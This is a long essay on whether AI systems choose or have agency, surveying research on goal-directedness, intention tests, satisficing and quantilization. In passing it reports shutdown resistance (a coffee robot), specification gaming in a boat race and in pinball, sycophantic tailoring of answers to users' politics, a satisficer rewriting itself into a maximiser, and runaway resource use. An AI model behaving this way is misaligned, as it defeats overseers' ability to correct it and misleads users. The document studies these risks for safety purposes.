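Jaeger, that paper's first author, also makes the case on his own in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which compares organisms with algorithms on three points.

The most important is self-manufacture. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings. The membrane, made of those same fats and proteins, maintains these surroundings by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process depends on the others, so the cell continually produces itself. Staying alive is therefore a goal that nobody gave it. Jaeger accepts that software can imitate this circularity, but says current AI systems aren't organised this way. He also thinks a simulated cell would leave out some of what a real one can do.

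He also argues that artificial agents differ from cells in their embodiment. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run any program. A cell has no such division, because its genome specifies the enzymes that read and copy it. A program in a robot acts through sensors and motors that somebody else built and connected, while a bacterium makes its own.

The last point is the distinction between small and large worlds. An organism in a large world has to decide which aspects of its situation are relevant in order to choose well. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because it would need a well-defined set of possibilities to search, and defining that set already requires knowing what is relevant.

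Jaeger concedes that algorithms can have purposes, select among tasks without a person's direct involvement and contain models of the physical world. He denies that this makes them agents, because their purposes always ultimately come from a person. He applies this to large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, as well. He would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm".

He also predicts that algorithms won't be able to compete with people on ambiguous or ill-defined problems. We can test that prediction by seeing how well programs perform, but we can't test his claim about agency that way, because on his account a program that outperformed people at everything would still not be an agent if it didn't manufacture itself.

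### Which of these points concern choice?

Much of Jaeger's case doesn't bear on either of the things that thin choice requires, a repertoire and sensitivity to likely results.

A thermostat gives a fixed response to each stimulus without any forecast, but a draughts program searches ahead, and Jaeger and colleagues admit that machines can simulate future steps. So when they call machines "purely reactive", they must mean that machines carry out somebody else's task. They also count economies, not just organisms, as anticipatory systems.

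Needing an outside trigger doesn't rule out choice either. A program can run for years after someone starts it, and a bacterium's life also began with an event it didn't cause, the division of its parent cell.

The program's small world does not rule out choice either. A person playing draughts against the program faces the same board, rules and finite set of moves, and nobody doubts that the person chooses. Jaeger can fairly say that the person had to decide whether to play draughts at all, but that is a different choice from where to move next.

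### Whose target is it?

A bacterium's response rule comes from natural selection, so the bacterium didn't set its own target any more than a program does. If a program has learned draughts by playing against itself, more of its behaviour may come from its own past results than is true of the bacterium.

Jaeger and colleagues could answer that natural selection isn't a person, so nobody imposed the cell's goal. But if a random process assembled an identical draughts program, nobody would have given that program its target, and it would still play exactly the same moves. It would be strange if it chose those moves and the designed program did not.

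A better reply is that staying alive is a bacterium's own goal in a way that winning is not a draughts program's, because the bacterium's activity keeps it alive. When it swims into richer water, the sugar supplies energy and material for new receptors, motors and membrane, which allow it to keep swimming. If it fails to find food for long enough, it dies. The program is the same after a loss as after a win. As Jaeger points out, people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting how well it works.

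This is a real difference, though its boundaries are less clear than Jaeger suggests. Laboratories routinely freeze *E. coli* and revive it years later, so software can't differ from life just because it can be stored. Once thawed, though, a cell has to work to stay alive again, unlike a reloaded program. A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low also helps to keep itself running, although it doesn't make the battery. Organisms also sometimes act against their own survival. Jaeger mentions those that sacrifice themselves for offspring or relatives, which biologists explain by shared genes. A bird that flies at a fox to protect its chicks endangers itself, but it could have stayed away.

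People also choose in pursuit of goals that aren't their own. A solicitor selling a client's house pursues the client's goal, and she still chooses whether to ask for £290,000 or £300,000. Her own goals may explain why she took the job, but the likely responses of buyers explain the price she picks. If the definition of choice also required self-manufacture, machines would not choose, but that would follow from the added requirement and not from how they select their moves.

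### Accounts that let machines in

Wong (2025) complains that writers on AI mostly assume that artificial systems can act, without asking whether artificial agency is possible. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that it is. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he defends engineers' habit of calling some learning systems agents and not others.

Butlin's argument depends on how artificial systems learn. In supervised learning, a program learns to match correct answers. If it labels photographs, its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards that depend on how things turn out, and its actions affect the situations it meets later. Suppose that turning left in a maze earns one point and leads to a dead end, while turning right earns nothing but leads to five points two moves later. Reinforcement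 learning can favour the right turn because it leads to the later reward. Butlin thinks a system trained this way is an agent because it is sensitive to how useful an action is for later results.

Language models are hard to classify because they usually go through two kinds of training. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text, which resembles supervised learning, and then usually reward them for useful answers or completed tasks. On Butlin's account, the rewards would matter more than the training on text in deciding whether the model is an agent, even though the training on text is much longer.

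Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that a single yes-or-no answer loses too much. He describes five dimensions on which systems can differ:

- **Goal-directedness:** the system tends towards certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. Bacteria and chess programs both have this in a minimal form.
- **Autonomy:** it starts its own behaviour, and at higher levels relies on what it has learned. A chatbot that waits for a message lacks even the minimal form, while a program that plays a video game continuously has it.
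- **Efficacy:** it changes the world without a person carrying out its instructions.
- **Planning:** it has learned to take steps that are useful only because of what they lead to.
- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons, which may require an ability to reflect on them and reject them.

This explains why people who compare bacteria with software often misunderstand each other. A bacterium moves by itself and acts directly on its surroundings but doesn't plan, whereas a language model may solve problems that take many steps yet do nothing until somebody writes to it. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise suggests treating agency as having several dimensions instead of looking for one definition.

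Dung's rule for planning fits thin choice less well because he counts sensitivity to useful steps only if the system learned it. A chess program with only hand-written rules would score nothing for planning, even if it searched ten moves ahead and its forecasts determined every move. Learning makes a system more flexible, but a forecast can influence an action without relying on learned rules.

Dung also disagrees with Butlin about reasons. In a later paper, Butlin argued that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment act for reasons, because they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this describes goal-directed control, which the devaluation test detects in rats. Acting for reasons in the full sense requires beliefs that belong to the system, and probably the ability to examine them. Thin choice requires neither, so both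 philosophers could accept that these learners choose in the thin sense.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead proposes one essential property, the ability to model the results of different possible actions. The definition is meant to cover artificial systems as well as natural ones. The draughts program would meet it more easily than *E. coli*, which is nearly the reverse of Jaeger's result. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the search for such a property. They regard agency as something people attribute to one another and to machines, and they warn that companies may attribute it to software to escape blame. Their warning is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't explain how the software selects what to do.

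### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as any system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it aims for only 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Aiming right succeeds if the mouse doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

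0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Aiming left therefore succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter can change where the cheese tends to be, or make the ice so slick that the mouse slips three times out of four.

| What the experimenter changes | Cheese if the mouse aims right | Cheese if the mouse aims left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
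| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that aims right in order to get cheese should switch to the left after either change and go back to the right after both. A mouse that always aims right will behave correctly in the first and last rows, but only by luck. The test needs a change large enough to reverse the best action. If the cheese were on the right 60 per cent of the time, aiming right would still be better, so even a perfect mouse would keep aiming right.

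The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting it learn from many trials under the new conditions and then looking at what it settles on. Moving the cheese once, without warning, wouldn't be a fair test. Testing after learning distinguishes an agent from a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock will not adjust to a wider pipe however many trials it is given.

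A thermostat fails in much the same way. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. During training, a program's policy changes when its actions start to have different effects. Once developers freeze the policy and put it to use, the program generally stops adapting. So on this definition the training process is an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't.

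A single bacterium also has a frozen policy. If aspartate began to lead to poison, the cell would still swim towards it. Its lineage could adapt, as bacteria did when Tagkopoulos and colleagues reversed what usually followed warming. Anyone who counts the cell as an agent because natural selection shaped its policy should also count the frozen program, because training shaped its policy. The policy-adaptation test does not separate the two, so Jaeger and colleagues would need self-manufacture to distinguish them.

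It is hard to decide what counts as a change of policy. A thermostat connected to a heat pump that can heat or cool might receive a signal showing which mode is on and have a rule for each. When the mode changes, it reverses its behaviour and seems to pass the test that the simpler thermostat failed, but its complete set of rules hasn't changed. A designer could add signals and rules until the device coped with every change that anyone had thought of. The most informative changes are therefore those that neither the design nor the training allowed for.

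### Adapting without retraining

A frozen language model's internal settings stay the same while people use it, but what it writes depends on everything in the current conversation. If it receives a message that a button now opens a door instead of closing it, the model may immediately use the button differently.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton's definition. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They judge that a thermostat has no outcome model and does not adapt. They credit a language model with adapting through context, but place its outcome model at the lowest level, mere correlation between prompts and responses. They place self-driving cars higher because these model the effects of their own steering and braking.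 These grades are judgements in a position paper, not experimental results. They also limit their claim to freedom in choosing the means to a given goal, as in Ackoff's purposive class.

A language model that is part of a larger system can also use information stored outside the model. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that experiments on business records by changing a field, observing what else changes and writing a rule. For example, if raising the quantity on an order also changes the total, a rule probably links the two. When the business system's behaviour changes, the agent can add, refine or drop rules, and it uses the current rules to predict the effects of later changes. Nobody retrains the language model, so the agent adapts only by changing its written rules.

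The agent acted and so acquired a model of what actions do. Whether it "adapts" depends on what counts as the agent. The language model alone stays the same, but the larger system, which includes its rules and access to the records, changes. After the experiments, however, the agent only answers questions from its finished rules. It therefore shows that a system with a frozen language model can learn the consequences of actions, but not that it then selects actions because of them.

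### Choosing without deciding

In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, the computer scientist Jan Bergstra (2012) separates choosing from deciding, and uses "action determination" for selecting the next action from a set of possibilities. A driver does this when a traffic light turns red and she brakes or carries on. Robots and other software agents do it constantly.

Taking a decision, in Bergstra's sense, requires much more. The decider acts in a recognised role, with explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the decision will serve them. The decision also produces a piece of information that leads others to act, as when someone signs a contract to buy a second-hand car. Bergstra doubts that animals ever do this and considers it an advanced but not impossible feature for software. He admits that his definition is unusual, but he comes close to stating the thin view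 for machines in his heading "Software agents choose without deciding".

Language-model agents have made part of Bergstra's distinction easier to apply to artificial agents. They often write plans that other programs carry out, and such a plan can serve as the intermediate piece of information. Bergstra found it hard to imagine an artificial agent with the authority that a decision requires, unless it was impersonating a person. A company could supply that authority by letting an agent place orders on its behalf.

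### A formal test for intention

Thin choice doesn't require intention, but some machines might have intentions anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be at least as good as the one it chose, were that outcome guaranteed under the different action.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the insurance pays £50,000 and the garage is worth £10,000, so the fire leaves him £40,000 better off. He intended to get the money, because if he would receive the £50,000 without a fire, he would do better to leave the garage alone. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would, because burning the garage would still leave him better off if the car were certain to be destroyed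 anyway.

Steps towards a goal also count as intended. If a robot fetching coffee resists being switched off because it couldn't otherwise finish, it intends to stay on. If it were guaranteed to stay on anyway, it wouldn't need to resist. Its reason for persisting would be the coffee, not the precariousness that Jaeger requires.

The answer depends on the agent's beliefs and values, which nobody can read directly in a machine. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with the one based on beliefs and values if the system acts optimally under every such guarantee and departs from its original policy only for a strict gain. A satisficer may not meet these conditions, since it may switch between two acceptable options for no gain.

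The behavioural version is also broad. A thermostat leaves the heating off if sunshine keeps the room warm, and a careless observer could conclude from this that the thermostat had intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this breadth and say that their definition suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational maximiser.

Ward and colleagues apply their account of intention to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In one set of experiments, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and ran on to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places collected the coin wherever it was, and Ward and colleagues conclude that this program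 did intend to get it. On levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the two programs could have looked equally purposeful.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get help. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at the fruit until the user said the word. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting.

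In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence named the explosive, which alerted the model to what it was translating or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Adding a guarantee to a prompt can therefore change other things that affect the model's behavior.

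These are a few hand-made demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models satisfy their assumptions. Changing one reply when an outcome has already happened is also weak evidence of the commitment that intention involves. Stronger evidence would be a model that looked for another route after each of several obstacles.

### Four artificial systems

Artificial systems can meet the conditions for thin choice in very different ways, as the example of a delivery robot shows. The robot can reach a lift by corridor A or corridor B, and A is normally better.

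Suppose first that the robot stores a score for each corridor, 8 for A and 6 for B, and after each trip moves the score of the corridor it used a fifth of the way towards the result. If somebody blocks A, so that using it earns 0, its score falls to 6.4 and then to 5.12. The robot makes two wasted trips before it switches to B. If its makers have frozen the scores, it will keep trying A indefinitely.

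A robot that plans with a map can switch from A to B without a wasted trip. Once it learns that A is blocked, it updates the map, predicts that A no longer leads to the lift and takes B. If it doesn't learn this, its map will be out of date and it will make the same mistake as the robot with frozen scores.

If a language model controls the robot, a message that A is closed may be enough to make it take B. It might do so because it predicts that A would leave it stuck, or because people in the text it learned from usually take another road when they hear that one is closed. We can't tell which from this behaviour alone.

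| System | Repertoire | How likely results affect the action | If an action's effects change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heating on or off | The designer's forecast, and feedback from the temperature | It keeps to its old rule |
| Learner with stored action values | Every action that has a score | A record of past results | It changes after some failures, if it is still learning |
| Planner with a world model | Every action the model covers | A prediction made before acting | It changes as soon as somebody or something updates the model |
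| Language-model agent | Text, and any tools it can use | Past training, the current text and perhaps a prediction | It can change at once if the text reports it, but it may not |

All four satisfy the thin definition because it allows any route from likely results to action. The stricter version, which requires the individual to select the action and to have learned or predicted its results, excludes the thermostat. It includes the planner and a learner whose scores come from its own trips. If a company copies those scores into a thousand new robots that cannot update them, each new robot acts on results that happened to another machine, much as a bacterium acts on results that happened to its ancestors.

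None of the four manufactures itself, so none meets Jaeger's further condition, but the planner's choice of corridor B depends just as much on where B leads.

### How goal-directed are language models?

Giving a language model a goal doesn't ensure that the model will pursue it. A model that fails may lack the ability to succeed, or may have the ability and not use it. Psychologists face a similar problem with people and sometimes measure how long somebody persists with a difficult task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two explanations by measuring how fully a model uses its relevant abilities to pursue a given goal.

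In an invented example, a job has three steps, and one model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time when it does the step alone. If the steps are independent, it should complete the job about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). It completes the job 40 per cent of the time, little more than half the predicted rate. A weaker model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, which predicts a completion rate of 22 per cent, and it completes the job 20 per cent of the time. The weaker model makes fuller use of its abilities, but an ordinary test score would show only that it completes the job less often.

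The 2025 evaluation found that most of the models it tested fell short of full goal-directedness. This matters for choice because an action is poor evidence of sensitivity to consequences if the model could have recognised it as useless. The evaluation also cites research in which models failed to ask for information they needed.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal, because it may be pursuing a different one. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of a model that adapts its answers to a user's political views, perhaps to please the user or earn more reward. The paper suggests measuring coherence by how similar a system's goals are across its decisions, and notes that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make a system more coherent. It also contrasts language models, which express a desire for self-preservation, with navigation systems, which are somewhat goal-directed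 but show no such drive. Jaeger would reply that a model can write that it wants to survive without having anything to lose, and that statement alone gives no reason to disagree with him.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical of attempts to measure goal-directedness. An observer does have to pick a candidate goal before measuring anything. But two observers who agree on a goal and on a change to the environment can still discover that one system responds to the change and another doesn't, as with the two CoinRun programs.

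### Do written forecasts guide what they do?

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to show directly that they project consequences. In one of Ward's demonstrations, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first and acted accordingly, hinting at a fruit that monkeys like and moving on to "banana" once the user had said it.

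That doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the behaviour. The same internal process could have produced both, and the model might have given the same hints without writing out its reasoning. The 2025 evaluation cites a finding that written reasoning sometimes makes models more goal-directed and sometimes less, but this doesn't show whether the model acts on the particular consequences it predicts.

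An experimenter could test whether a robot's written forecast affects its action by editing the forecast. Suppose that the robot's language model writes "corridor A leads to the lift, and corridor B is blocked" and then takes A. The experimenter swaps the letters, leaves everything else the same and lets the model continue. If it now takes B, the forecast affects its action. If it still takes A, the forecast had little effect on its choice. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made similar edits in 2023, inserting mistakes into models' written reasoning about test questions. The models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. The study tested answers to questions rather than actions in an environment, and the models are now old, so the result can't settle how a current agent behaves.

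Whether a written prediction can guide an action also depends on which the agent writes first. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for a language model playing a game of scientific discovery, which has to give a thought, then an action, then a prediction on each turn. If the model writes them in that order, it commits to the action before it writes the prediction, so the written prediction can't have guided that action, although an unwritten one might have. The written prediction could still affect later turns if the model compares it with what happened and acts differently when the two disagree.

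## Can artificial agents be built to stop at good enough?

Developers usually build agents to score as high as possible on some measure. If the measure leaves something out, an agent may score well by doing the wrong thing. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the example of a program trained on a boat-racing game, which went round in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. An agent that stopped at a good-enough score might do less of this. It might also learn faster, because it wouldn't have to identify the best option. A design can provide one of these benefits without the other.

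### Learning with a threshold

In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several levers to pull and sees the payout. Each lever has a fixed average payout that the learner doesn't know. Researchers usually judge the learner by its regret, which is how much less it earns than it would have by pulling the best lever every time.

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, compare each lever with a threshold instead, as Simon's house seller compared offers with his aspiration level. If the threshold is S and a lever pays m on average, each pull of it falls short by

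shortfall = max(S − m, 0)

They also let the learner tolerate some doubt, δ. A pull adds its shortfall to the learner's *satisficing regret* unless the learner is more than 1 − δ confident that the lever meets the threshold. With δ at 0.05, a learner that is 96 per cent confident adds no regret, even if it is mistaken. Such a learner settles on acceptable levers after a finite time, whereas one that requires certainty (δ = 0) never stops exploring, because no finite number of pulls can make it certain.

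Suppose three levers pay 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on average, and the threshold is 0.7. Each pull of the second lever costs 0.1 in ordinary regret but nothing in satisficing regret. This saves a lot of exploration. A classic result by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins implies that a learner that keeps its ordinary regret low must try each inferior lever at least about

2 × σ² × ln(T) / (gap)²

times in T pulls, where σ is the spread of the payouts and the gap is how far the lever falls below the best one. With σ at 0.5 and a million pulls, that means about 690 tries of the second lever but only 19 of the third. Nearly all the exploration goes into distinguishing two levers that are both good enough, and a satisficer can skip it.

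Reverdy and colleagues believed that satisficing regret would still grow for ever, though slowly, if the learner wanted certainty. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, found a mistake in the argument. It required the learner to find every lever above the threshold, when one is enough. They drop δ, count every shortfall, and give a simple rule that works whenever the best lever exceeds the threshold:

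1. Pull each lever once.
2. If any lever's average so far meets the threshold, pull the one with the highest average.
3. Otherwise, pull a lever at random.

For each lever below the threshold, the expected total shortfall is at most g + 2/g + 2g/h², where g is the lever's shortfall per pull and h is the margin by which the best lever exceeds the threshold. In the example, g is 0.4 and h is 0.2, so the limit is 25.4, however many pulls the learner makes.

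The learner must keep checking the lever it has settled on. If it explored for a while and then committed permanently to one lever, with a 1 per cent chance of having picked the bad one, its expected shortfall over a million pulls would be about 4,000. Under Michel and colleagues' rule, it starts exploring again if its lever's average drops below the threshold.

They also give an algorithm for cases where the threshold may be unreachable. When no lever seems able to meet the threshold, the learner goes back to looking for the best one, whereas Simon's chooser would lower its aspiration level. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner extend the approach to tasks where each action also affects the situations that follow. They point out that many of these tasks have plenty of good solutions but no obvious best one.

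*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) deals with problems that can have infinitely many options, such as setting a price. Its method first runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks at random one of the options it tried. It tests that option repeatedly, calculates a cautious estimate of its average reward, and keeps the option until the estimate falls below the threshold, then starts again. The total shortfall again has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the learner runs, but a demanding threshold increases the shortfall. With a finite number of options, halving the margin between the threshold and the best option doubles the shortfall that no method can avoid in the worst case.

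Feng and colleagues suggest using their method where people already work to a target, such as running a cloud service that must answer 99 per cent of requests on time. Judged by its results, the method satisfices, though it may use an optimiser to search. Satisficing regret also doesn't penalise a learner for exceeding the target. A learner that always pulls the 0.9 lever has no satisficing regret, so the measure allows a learner to stop at good enough but doesn't require it to.

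### The best program for the machine

An agent may also accept an imperfect result because it has run out of time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its hardware allows:

best program = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here l can be any program the machine M can run, and V is the average score the program earns on that machine in the set of environments E. Their example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory playing tournament chess. A program that worked through every possible continuation would find a perfect move but lose on time. But only a finite number of programs fit in the memory, so at least one must have the best expected results.

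A smaller example uses three procedures from the paper. The first takes two seconds and yields 0.2 on average, the second takes five seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds and yields 0.7. If the agent must act within six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. The designer makes this comparison in advance, so the agent doesn't need to decide how long to think.

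Russell and Subramanian say that researchers following Simon could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but only for an agent whose design was otherwise fixed. Bounded optimality compares every design the machine can run, with or without an aspiration level, and selects the one that scores highest, which might be a program that satisfices. If the deadline moves from six seconds to ten, the best program becomes one that runs the seven-second procedure, even if 0.5 was enough.

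### Could a satisficer become a maximiser?

Neither a threshold nor a deadline prevents an agent from doing something extreme. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. In his example, a satisficer needs an expected total of nine paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten. If it can rewrite its own program, it can also meet the threshold by becoming a paperclip maximiser. A maximiser would always take the action with the most expected paperclips, so it should do at least as well as the satisficer. Becoming one may also be simpler than working out how to make the paperclips.

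This shows that a satisficer would find the change acceptable, not that it would prefer it. The argument also assumes that the agent can rewrite itself or build another agent, which a learner that can only pull levers can't do. The agent must expect the new maximiser to work and to have the same goal. Other agents must not punish it for becoming a maximiser, an exception Armstrong himself mentioned. Finally, the threshold must be only a minimum, with no penalty for making too many paperclips or for the damage done in making them.

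Even a small chance of the satisficer becoming a maximiser could matter. Suppose it picks at random from 1,000 acceptable plans for each decision, and one of those plans turns it into a maximiser. After 1,000 decisions, the chance that it has changed is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. It probably won't change back, because a maximiser would normally expect fewer paperclips if it did.

### Picking from the top of a trusted list

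Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* that would be less likely to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its place, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

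With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.01, it picks from the best ten. Each of the ten had a 1 in 1,000 chance under the trusted distribution and now has a 1 in 10 chance, which is 100 times as high. The other 990 have no chance. In general, if D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now suppose that each action does an amount of harm, c(a), that the score leaves out, and that c(a) is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all the actions. Replacing each Q(a) with D(a)/q can't make this sum smaller, so

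expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution) / q

With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If one of the 1,000 actions does £1 million of damage and the others do none, the expected damage is £1,000 under the trusted distribution. Under the quantilizer, it is £100,000 if the damaging action is among the top ten, and zero otherwise. A maximiser does £1 million of damage if that action scores highest.

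The bound also covers building a maximiser. If a person in the agent's place would do this once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 will do it at most once in 10,000. MIRI makes the more general point that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize.

The protection weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Over three steps, it could make a harmful sequence a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as under the trusted distribution. It could instead rank complete plans and pick once, but then somebody would have to supply a trusted distribution of complete plans. The agent also can't pick anything that has no chance under the trusted distribution, so it would miss a cure that no person would have thought of trying.

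The bound holds only if the hidden effects are never good. Suppose that 990 of the actions each do a hidden good worth 1, while the ten that score highest each do a hidden harm of 99. An action drawn from the trusted distribution does no net harm on average, because the good and harm cancel out, but the quantilizer always picks one of the ten and does 99 units of harm. Carey proved a version of the guarantee that covers such cases if there is a known limit to how good the hidden effects can be. With no limit in either direction, only imitating the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

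Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks where the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Score given to the agent | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
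| Making a simulated robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

By the designer's real measure, the quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation, and that was in the hopping task, where the guarantee doesn't apply. In pinball, where it does, imitation did better. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for avoiding maximisation than for quantilizing.

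MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, but a quantilizer selects actions by rank, while Simon's chooser uses a threshold. A quantilizer that picks from the best ten of 1,000 actions excludes 890 acceptable actions if 900 are good enough, and it still picks one of the best ten if none are.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on agents that aim for a target range and don't try to exceed it. In a method he published with Simon Dima and others in 2024, the agent receives a target for the expected total of some quantity and keeps that target within reach as events unfold.

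Suppose a shop's ordering program should end the month with 60 boxes on average, and it is considering a supplier who delivers promptly half the time. After a prompt delivery, its later orders could bring the expected total to anything from 40 to 100. After a late one, the range would be 20 to 60. Averaging the two gives this supplier a range of 30 to 80. The target of 60 is 60 per cent of the way along that range, so the program can set its next target 60 per cent of the way along whichever range it ends up with:

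- after a prompt delivery, 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76
- after a late delivery, 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 44

These average 60, as required. If one supplier's range is entirely below the target and another's entirely above it, the program can choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average meet the target. The published method can also handle several quantities, such as boxes and money spent, without combining them into one score.

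This target gives a program no reason to become a box maximiser, because that would produce far too many boxes. But the target only constrains the average, so the program could end half its months with no boxes and the other half with 120. Many policies usually meet the same target, so Heitzig and colleagues suggest using extra safety criteria to pick a cautious one, though these criteria are rules of thumb and don't guarantee safety.

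An upper limit also doesn't prevent an agent from going to extremes to make sure it has reached its target. Armstrong noted that a maximiser with no use for extra paperclips might still count the ones it had over and over. An ordering program that maximised its chance of having exactly 60 boxes might never stop checking them. Aiming only for an average gives the program no reason to keep checking, but doesn't rule it out.

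### Language models with limits

People who use language-model agents often just describe a limit in words. In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose tested whether models would keep to such limits in long text-based simulations. In some tasks, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, and both too much and too little counted as failures. In others, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals that each had diminishing returns.

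The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, often did well at first, and in some runs they did well to the end. In other runs, they began taking more and more of one quantity, or pursued one goal and neglected the others, and they usually didn't recover.

A model that keeps to a limit for many steps has probably understood the instruction. Its later failure may reflect a hidden tendency to maximise, but a simpler explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns in the text they are given, so a few rising amounts in the record could lead a model to write a larger one next. Replacing those amounts with steady ones, without changing the state of the simulation, would help to test this. If the model then returned to its target, the pattern was probably responsible. The models tested were also small and are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current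 ones. Long runs still matter, because a rare change that seldom reverses becomes likely over enough steps, as it does for Armstrong's satisficer.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway use of resources among the recurring failures of deployed agents. Operating systems treat the end of a program as an event and don't weigh stopping against the value of carrying on. Foster wants resource budgets to be a basic part of how agents run. A budget limits waste, but it doesn't test whether the result is good enough. An agent with £20 to spend on searching for a flight might find a good one after £2 and spend the other £18 looking for something slightly better. With a threshold for an acceptable flight, the agent would stop at £2. The agent would still need the budget, because there may be no flight that meets the threshold.

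An agent may also have to decide whether to start. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) imagines a personal assistant that receives three signals within a short time. An important system at the user's workplace reports a serious problem, relatives are writing about something at school, and a health monitor shows that the user has been still for hours. The assistant could understand all three signals and still fail by interrupting the user three times. Ferreira therefore includes waiting, asking and deliberately doing nothing among the agent's options. An agent with these options could choose to stop once it had met a goal. The paper reports no experiments, so we don't know how well such an agent would judge when to hold back.

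### What an organism's needs add

A hungry animal usually stops eating without anyone setting a limit. Each mouthful is worth less than the one before, and eventually another would do more harm than good. The threshold in a satisficing bandit problem does not stop an agent in this way, because exceeding it carries no penalty.

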